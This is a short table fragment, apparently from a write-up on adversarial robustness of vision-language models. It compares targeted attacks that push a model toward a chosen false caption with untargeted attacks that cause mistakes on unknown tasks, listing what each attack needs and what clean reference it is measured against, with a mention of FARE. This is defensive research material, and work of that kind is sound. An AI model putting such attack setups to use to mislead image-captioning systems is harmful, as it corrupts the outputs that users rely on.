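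| A chosen false description | Targeted | The exact sentence if wording matters; a target image and text if only the subject does | Correct captions, or the source image alone |
| Mistakes on an unknown task | Untargeted | The source image alone, with answers checked on several tasks | The source image alone, as in FARE |
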